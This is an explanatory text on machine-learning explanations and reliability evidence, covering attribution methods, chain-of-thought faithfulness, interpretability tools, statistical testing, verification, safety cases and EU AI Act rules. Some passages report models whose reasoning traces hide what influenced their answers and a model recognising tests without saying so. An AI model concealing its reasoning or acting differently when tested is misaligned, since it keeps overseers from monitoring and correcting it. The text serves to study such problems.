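SHAP, a widely used method, adds the features in every possible order and averages what each contributes. The film adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after the logo, so its score is 20. The logo adds 50 points if it comes first and 70 if it comes after the film, so its score is 60. The two scores add up to the full 80-point rise from 10% to 90%.

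LIME, another popular method, makes altered copies of the input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple formula in which each feature adds a fixed amount, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. If a copy with one feature removed gets half the original's weight, and the copy with both removed gets a quarter, the film scores about 23 and the logo about 63. Removing each feature in turn from the original parcel gives 30 and 70. All three calculations describe the same model correctly. They differ because the film matters more when the logo is present, which a single score per feature cannot capture.

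A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would change the model's answer. Removing the logo lowers the probability of "bag" to 20% and changes the answer to "box", while removing the film leaves the answer as "bag". The explanation is true because the program has run the altered input through the model. But dozens of counterfactuals may be true for someone refused a loan, and the program may pick one she can't act on, such as being ten years older.

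Some models need no separate explanation because people can read them directly. Examples are short lists of rules, small decision trees and models that add up a score for each feature. Language models can write an account of their reasoning, and researchers can study the activity inside a network.

### Saliency maps from scrambled networks

For images, attribution methods often produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly influenced the answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. A map that explains what the network has learned should then change completely.

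Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would affect the output, changed as the network was randomised, and so did maps from a method called GradCAM. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM gave almost the same maps even after all the training had been erased. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model. With two other methods, people could still make out the bird in the picture after much of the network had been randomised, although the correlation between the old and new scores had fallen to zero.

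*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) accepts the principle but disputes some of the verdicts. Its experiments used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided BackProp highlighted the right object and passed the check, giving visibly different maps for an untrained network. The original experiment is therefore strong evidence that a convincing map may contain no information about the model, but weaker evidence that any particular method is always useless.

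### Six methods for the same prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two of them almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same position. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

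Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. For example, if a model computes 3a + b and the input is a = 1 and b = 10, the gradient scores are 3 and 1, so a ranks first, because a small change in a has more effect. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 3 and 10, so b ranks first, because b contributes more to this output. Both rankings are faithful to the model. Krishna and colleagues found that these two methods consistently disagreed on their tabular data.

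Disagreement between explanation methods still matters to anyone who has to act on the result. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolved such disagreements. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. A bank that wants a harmless-looking reason for a refusal could also run six methods and report the explanation it prefers.

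LIME and most versions of SHAP can explain the same prediction differently each time they are run, because they test a random sample of altered inputs. If two features' true scores differ by 2 points and the sampling error in that difference has a standard deviation of 2 points, the weaker feature will rank first in about 16% of runs. Four times as many samples would reduce this to about 2%. Krishna and colleagues used large samples, so sampling error is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement they found between methods.

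### What reasoning traces leave out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, looks like an explanation of the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether traces mention what influenced the answer. Twelve openly available models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included a citation of a Stanford professor and a claim that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. The experiment took 41,832 runs, and in 10,276 of those with a written hint, the model switched to the hinted answer.

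Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace acknowledged relying on the hint. It found that 69.7% did, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The number of parameters a model used per token was a poor predictor of its rate.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A second classifier, which counted any telltale phrase and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of models, gave a rate of 82.6% for the same cases. For the professor hint, Sonnet's rate was 53.9% and the second classifier's was 97.3%. Nearly every trace therefore seems to have mentioned the professor, but in Sonnet's judgement, the stated argument in almost half of them did not rest on his opinion. An investigator who searched the traces for the word "professor" would greatly overestimate how often they acknowledge the hint's influence.

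The lowest rate, 35.5%, was for the hint about an earlier conversation, and it is probably too low. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, and in those cases a trace that doesn't mention the hint is faithful. When Young moved the target answer to the top of the list without adding any text, models switched 186 times. If that is roughly the most switches chance would produce for each kind of hint, up to 186 of the 650 switches for the earlier-conversation hint may have been unrelated to it. Excluding all 186 would raise the rate to about 50%, which is still poor.

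Users who see only the final answer learn much less. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and 0%. In the refund case, the agent's log could therefore be much more informative than its letter to the customer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) also found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other language models do.

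A correct answer is little evidence that the reasoning trace is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between correctness and faithfulness across models and datasets. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, accordingly count a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure. They also require traces to be stable enough that repeated runs don't contradict one another when the system claims to be certain.

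Even a trace that leaves nothing out may not show which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut traces off after each step, had the model finish from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally important, but the first had no effect, while the second raised the chance of the original answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the traces were only partly able to pick out the important steps. Training a model for the task helped a good deal with traces that led to wrong answers, but much less with those that led to correct ones.

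Du and colleagues also report that in 61% of its responses, a small model with its reasoning mode on was already likely at the first step to reach the right answer. This shows that the model could reach the answer by many routes, so no single sentence in the trace was essential. Their conclusion that such problems are "effectively solved before the response begins" goes too far, because each of the 50 continuations contained its own reasoning.

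Their data also suggest that running a model again after a wrong answer would often produce a different answer, with a different trace explaining it. With reasoning mode off, only 1% to 3% of the wrong responses ended in an answer that the model had been more likely than not to reach from the start.

### Reading the activity inside a network

If the trace is incomplete, researchers can look at the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder breaks these into a small set of active features, each with a short label. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two models trained together, one that describes an activation in words and another that tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description. A smaller error in the rebuilt numbers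 means that the description must contain more information about the activation.

These tools have had practical successes. According to the research digest *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, natural-language autoencoders helped Anthropic trace unexpected Russian replies from its model Claude Opus 4.6 to malformed training data. Their output also contained signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which it never wrote this down. The threshold for counting an evaluation was 5%, uncomfortably close to the tool's 4% figure for ordinary conversations. Stronger evidence is that the signs changed as predicted when researchers made the tests more or less realistic.

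*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the three tools helped Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether editing a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. The researchers collected unexpected behaviours of two language models and measured how various edits to the prompt affected them. Claude then predicted whether a given edit would change a behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with up to five queries to one of the tools. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google.

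The tools' outputs usually described both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. When an edit did change a behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The tools' outputs sometimes revealed something useful, such as a memorised association, but they misled the predictor about as often. In the earlier studies where the tools did help, researchers had deliberately trained the models to hide something. The tools may therefore be better for raising suspicions than for establishing causes.

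Anthropic's interpretability team has stopped aiming for a full account of how networks work, partly for practical reasons of this kind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from complete reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

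Lindsey also gives a reason such tools are becoming more necessary. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, tests like Young's will cover a shrinking share of what determines a model's answers.

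### Equally accurate models with different reasons

An explanation that correctly describes one model can be wrong about its replacement. Many models can be equally accurate on the same data while using different features, as with the fifty image networks that differed only in their random seed. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

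Suppose 100 of 1,000 loan applicants have both a short employment history and high debts, 20 have only the short history, and 20 have only the high debts. Model A refuses everyone with a short history, and model B refuses everyone with high debts. If the two groups of 20 default equally often, the models are equally accurate, and they agree on 960 applicants. An applicant with both problems asks why model A refused her, and the bank correctly answers that she hasn't been in her job long enough. When she applies again a year later, the bank has retrained its system and now uses model B, which refuses her because of her debts.

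The bank could keep using the old model for people it has already given a reason, or at least explain its decisions again after every retraining. It could also train several equally accurate models and check whether they refuse the applicant for the same reason. If they don't, the data don't determine which reason is right, and a confident explanation from any single model will be misleading.

The Rashomon effect also comes up in a dispute about whether to explain opaque models at all. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use readable models instead for high-stakes decisions. A simple substitute that matched the opaque model on every input would make the opaque model unnecessary. If the substitute matches on only 90% of inputs, it misdescribes the model in at least one case in ten, and it may use different features even where the answers agree. Rudin also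 used the Rashomon effect to support her argument, reasoning that where many models are about equally accurate, there is a good chance that one of them is readable.

The usual reply is that complex models are often more accurate, as Krishna and colleagues point out. This reply is much stronger for photographs and free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself, than for tables of meaningful features, where it is frequently untrue. On the pneumonia records, the readable model did slightly better than a random forest. Krishna and colleagues also cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people less able to notice and correct a model's mistakes, so readability has limits as a safeguard. Rudin's argument about imperfect substitutes doesn't apply to counterfactual tests, which use the opaque model itself.

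For decisions based on tabular data, it seems reasonable to build a readable model first and to require anyone who prefers an opaque one to show a worthwhile gain in accuracy. For images and language, there is often no readable model, so people have to test whatever explanations they can get of the opaque ones.

### Testing an explanation on altered inputs

The most useful check is to derive a prediction from the explanation and test it. For example, Karvonen and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, whose two parameters were named "max" and "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9.

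If Gemma can't do the arithmetic, renaming the parameters should make no difference, but if the names mislead it, neutral names should remove the error. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. These results don't show what happens inside the network, but they rule out the first explanation, and programmers can use them to choose names that make the error less likely.

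Such a test needs enough repetitions, because outputs vary even without an edit. With 30 responses before an edit and 30 after it, chance alone produces differences with a standard deviation of up to 13 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as effective only if it changed the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 points, and as ineffective only if it changed it by 15 or less. They excluded the cases in between.

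The test also needs a comparison, such as the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues swapped in addition to the X-ray markers. If pasting a logo onto pictures of boxes makes the model label more of them as bags, but pasting a plain patch does the same, the test does not confirm a high SHAP score for the logo.

The same method works for reasoning traces. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factors presented as decisive in a trace and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removes real evidence from a forecasting model's prompt or inserts misleading evidence. If the forecast then moves from 70% to 40% but the reasons in the trace stay the same, the trace omits something that affected the forecast.

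## What counts as proof that a system is robust

An edited prompt or a pasted logo can test an explanation of one behaviour. A claim about a whole system, such as "this robot arm rarely drops a parcel", needs other kinds of evidence, and people must first agree on what the claim means. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it states what counts as failure, which conditions it covers and what evidence supports it.

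Whether a system counts as robust can depend on how failure is defined. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is unsupported and passes the case to a person. This is sensible, but the definition also needs to limit how many cases the system may pass on, because otherwise a system that passed on every case would count as perfectly reliable.

Failure counts also need to be compared with how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues analysed disengagements, occasions when a self-driving test car left autonomous mode, on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo reported 224 disengagements over about 2.7 million miles and its competitor Zoox reported 58 over about 98,000 miles, so Zoox's rate per mile was seven times as high. Even the rate is a weak measure of safety, because a disengagement is not a crash, and the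 count leaves out cases where a car does something dangerous and its human driver fails to react.

Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but Pan and colleagues could not distinguish this trend from no change after allowing for how much the monthly counts varied. The counts varied about twice as much as they would have if the events had been independent. Assuming independence would have given a standard error of 1.1 percentage points and made the fall look fairly convincing. The rates for Cruise and Pony AI clearly fell, by 7% and 14% a month.

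### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about

3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If an arm lifts 3,000 parcels without dropping any, its owner can therefore say with 95% confidence that it drops at most one in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a drop. A claim of one in a million needs 3 million lifts without a drop, or about 4.7 million with one drop. The lifts also have to be a fair sample of the work, since lifting the same box 3,000 times says almost nothing about bags.

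In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

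At the four million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving in February 2026, a fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. Deciding which deaths count is now harder than driving the distance. In January 2025, a speeding car hit several stationary vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The American death rate includes every death, whoever caused it, so a fair comparison has to include this one, even though few people would call it a failure of the Waymo. Counting one death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

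The national death rate also covers driving on country roads, which have more deaths per mile than city streets, as well as driving in snow, in old cars and by drunk drivers. Waymo's cars have driven mostly in cities with mild weather. Even 275 million such miles without a death would not show that they are as safe as people driving in the same places.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates faster. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that in 56.7 million miles of driving, its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers would be expected to have in the same cities. That is good evidence that the cars injure fewer people there, though it comes from the company. It makes a lower death rate likely but doesn't prove it, because fatal crashes may differ from those that injure people.

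### When old evidence stops counting

The 3/n bound applies only to the system tested, in the conditions sampled. A software update can remove one cause of failure and introduce another, and the old trials contain no information about the new one. Pan and colleagues therefore want developers to record every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects.

If test miles count only for the software version that drove them, it is almost impossible to rule out rare failures by driving. If a company replaces its software every 13 weeks and its fleet drives four million miles a week, each version covers 52 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper confidence bound on the death rate is 5.8 per 100 million miles, more than five times the American rate in RAND's calculation. To show a lower rate, the company has to argue that some of the evidence for earlier versions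 still applies. That argument is plausible if the company changed only the map display, but it is much harder to make after retraining a neural network, because retraining can change every number in the model, and nobody can list the behaviours that stayed the same.

A change in conditions weakens the bound in a similar way. If only 1% of a fleet's miles were in heavy rain, the bound for heavy rain is 100 times weaker than the overall one. If the cars have never driven in snow, n is zero and there is no bound for snow. This matters when a company takes the same software to a rainier city.

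### Stress tests and injected faults

Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures. Suppose one parcel in 10,000 arrives wet at a warehouse, and a robot arm drops one wet parcel in ten but no dry ones. The arm drops one parcel in 100,000 overall, so testers who use parcels as they arrive need about 300,000 lifts for a 95% chance of seeing a drop. If they wet the parcels themselves, they need 29 lifts. The second test measures the failure rate for wet parcels only, so testers also need to know what fraction of parcels arrive wet to calculate the overall rate for the warehouse.

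Pan and colleagues say testers can speed up testing like this by running more cycles, using harder inputs or making the surroundings harsher. In fault injection, testers break something on purpose, for example by unplugging a sensor or making a database return errors. Rabanser and colleagues did this with their agents' tools. In a 2024 experiment that Pan and colleagues summarise, researchers injected errors into a simulated car's programs for detecting objects and finding its position. Errors in one program triggered errors in others, which tests of each program alone could not have revealed.

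The usual objection is that testers find only the faults they thought to inject, and they might not have thought of the surge of requests in the San Francisco blackout. Nobody has a complete answer, but testers can reduce the problem by testing how the system responds to a failure, whatever caused it. The arm's brakes should hold whether its computer stopped because of heat, a bug or a severed cable, so stopping the computer tests for all three, along with causes nobody has listed.

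Incident records can also give a rough estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. A method developed by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If a warehouse has 200 incident reports, and 12 kinds of incident occur only once, the estimate is 6%. This estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, and it depends on how finely people sort incidents into kinds. The method also doesn't estimate how severe a new kind of incident would be.

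### Proving a property of a small network

Formal verification replaces samples with a proof. Take a tiny network that receives two numbers about an image, its brightness x₁ and its sharpness x₂. It calculates

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.85,

and answers "box" if s is above zero and "bag" otherwise. The property to prove is that the answer is "box" for every image with brightness between 0.4 and 0.6 and sharpness between 0.5 and 0.7.

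A quick method calculates the range of each part separately. In this region h₁ is at least 0.9 and h₂ is at most 0.1, so s is at least 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.85 = −0.05, which doesn't settle the question. The estimate is too pessimistic because h₁ is lowest when brightness is 0.4 and h₂ is highest when it is 0.6, and no image has both brightnesses.

Splitting the region into two cases gives the exact answer. If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₂ is zero and s = x₁ + x₂ − 0.85, which is at least 0.05. Otherwise s = 2x₂ − 0.85, which is at least 0.15. Since s is positive in both cases, the network outputs "box" throughout the region, including for combinations nobody has tested.

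The proof covers only images inside the region. If a lamp starts to fail and brightness drops to 0.2 while sharpness stays at 0.5, s falls to −0.15 and the answer changes to "bag". The proof also doesn't show that "box" is correct. An image of a bag with a brightness of 0.5 and a sharpness of 0.6 is inside the region, so the proof guarantees that the system will wrongly answer "box".

Verification programs automate this kind of reasoning, and the international standard described in CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* covers how to choose and apply them. The main difficulty is the number of cases. Each neuron whose sum can be positive or negative within the region may double that number, so 30 such neurons can produce more than a billion cases. The programs avoid most of these by finding better estimates, and they have become much faster. The 2022 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition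 for such programs, included VGG-16, an image network with about 138 million parameters, although most of the networks were far smaller. Qwen3-235B, the language model that gave 80 different answers to one prompt, has about 1,700 times as many parameters as VGG-16. Size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, though, because a large network is manageable if the region is small enough that most neurons' sums keep the same sign throughout it.

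For images, a proof usually covers every picture in which each pixel differs only slightly from the same pixel in a given photograph. Fog, a new camera angle or reflective film changes the pixels by far more, so the proof does not cover them. Proofs are more useful when the inputs are physical quantities. A much-studied set of experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft has five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds. Engineers can specify a set of inputs such as "the other aircraft is far away and much slower", and a pilot can judge whether a guarantee about the network's output in that situation would be useful.

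### The safety case and its critics

Since no single test or proof covers a whole system, engineers in several industries combine their evidence in a safety case. This is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Pan and colleagues recommend a similar document, which they call a reliability case, and include triggers for reviewing it. Part of one for the warehouse arm might look like this, with invented details:

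| Claim | Evidence | What reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The camera model misidentifies at most 2% of parcels | 5,000 labelled parcels from all twelve suppliers | A new supplier or a retrained model |
| A dropped parcel cannot land on anyone | Inspection of the fence and the sensor on its gate | A new layout |
| The brakes hold if the computer stops | Monthly tests with the computer cut off | A failed or missed test |

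Setting out the argument shows which evidence matters most. If the fence keeps everyone away from falling parcels, the camera's mistakes cost money but don't injure people, so a modest test of the camera may be enough. To fill in the third column, the owner must also decide in advance when old evidence stops counting.

Critics say a safety case can become a way to justify a decision that people have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the accident, had missed the dangers that destroyed it. He blamed, among other things, a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

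Nancy Leveson, co-author of the experiment with 27 programs, has argued that the format encourages this, because people who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. She would rather have them try to show that it is unsafe. One remedy is to give that task to an independent team and record its objections in the case. This is better than leaving the argument to the manufacturer, though the team still depends on the manufacturer for much of its information.

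A long argument can also be weaker than it looks. If a safety case depends on ten independent claims, and each is 95% certain, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. Reviewers who check the claims one at a time may find each convincing and never notice how low the combined probability is. Extra layers of protection help because the top-level claim can then still be true if one claim below it is false.

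### What Article 15 requires

The EU AI Act is an attempt to make developers provide such proof by law. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, systems that the Act classes as high-risk must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Backup and fail-safe plans are among the ways to achieve this, but the article does not require them.

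The phrase "as resilient as possible" does not specify a tolerance. No system could comply with it literally, because an engineer can always add another sensor. Read together with "appropriate", it presumably means as resilient as is reasonable given the risk, but a manufacturer and a regulator can disagree about what is reasonable. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare how far that accuracy may fall when conditions change. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines the gap between the law's terms and those of machine-learning research. An earlier version by Nolte et al. identifies shortcomings in the provisions themselves.

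The Act's duty on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. (Here the term means outputs that influence a system's later inputs, not a controller's loop.) But a model that never changes can also affect its own data, like the hypothetical one that decided which cancer patients got radiotherapy. Other parts of the Act may cover that case.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing whether someone should get a loan. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

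The amendment also affects the warehouse arm, because it moves machinery to the part of Annex I where Article 15 doesn't apply directly. Instead, the Commission has to add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and further units of the same model may stay on sale. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Retraining a system may end its exemption, but a change in the world does not, even though either can make old test results unreliable. A sepsis model that nobody had updated could therefore stay exempt through a new epidemic, when its old test results would be least reliable.

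### A standard that has started again

Companies will normally demonstrate compliance by following harmonised standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a system that meets these standards has a presumption of conformity. No harmonised standard for robustness exists yet. At the end of 2025, the expected one was prEN 18229-2, a draft titled "Accuracy and robustness". Its comment period closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian register entry in ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025).

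By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed a draft on transparency under the same number and had no part on robustness. The German register now lists accuracy and robustness separately, as Parts 4 and 5 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, both with a start date of 4 August 2026. The committee seems to have split the old draft and begun again on both subjects, less than 16 months before the first duties apply.

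The European standards bodies can save time by letting AI standards skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well, an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version, so errors that reviewers notice could remain in the first one. A general standard may also lack the figures that a manufacturer needs. Tamponi and colleagues found that the planned standards did not yet offer enough technical detail, and they propose adding layers for particular uses, kinds of data and models.

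Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide that is due for revision as standards appear. In one of its examples, developers test a system that detects false reports by taking reports that people have already labelled, randomly changing 5% of the words and checking that the answer stays the same. This test is easy to run, but it means ten random substitutions in a 200-word report, and real reports don't differ from each other in that way. A substitution can also change the meaning, so that the answer should change. AESIA acknowledges that such guarantees hold only around the tested examples, and recommends making the tests as extensive as possible.

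### How aviation does it

Aviation regulators require any failure that would prevent a large airliner from flying and landing safely to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours. No single fault may cause such a failure. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate directly would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, equivalent to 10,000 aircraft flying day and night for 34 years.

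Manufacturers calculate the risk of failure from the failure rates of parts and the way backups combine. They don't assign a failure rate to software. Instead, regulators require evidence about how the software was made. For the most critical programs, engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to a test. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change that decision's result on its own.

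Most of this evidence would be of little use in judging a neural network. The network's code mainly multiplies and adds, so a few images could run every line, whether or not the network had learned to recognise runways. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, and nobody can trace a requirement such as "recognise a runway in fog" to particular ones. The rule against single faults is easier to transfer because it applies to the whole aircraft, so a learned component may be wrong as long as something else prevents an accident.
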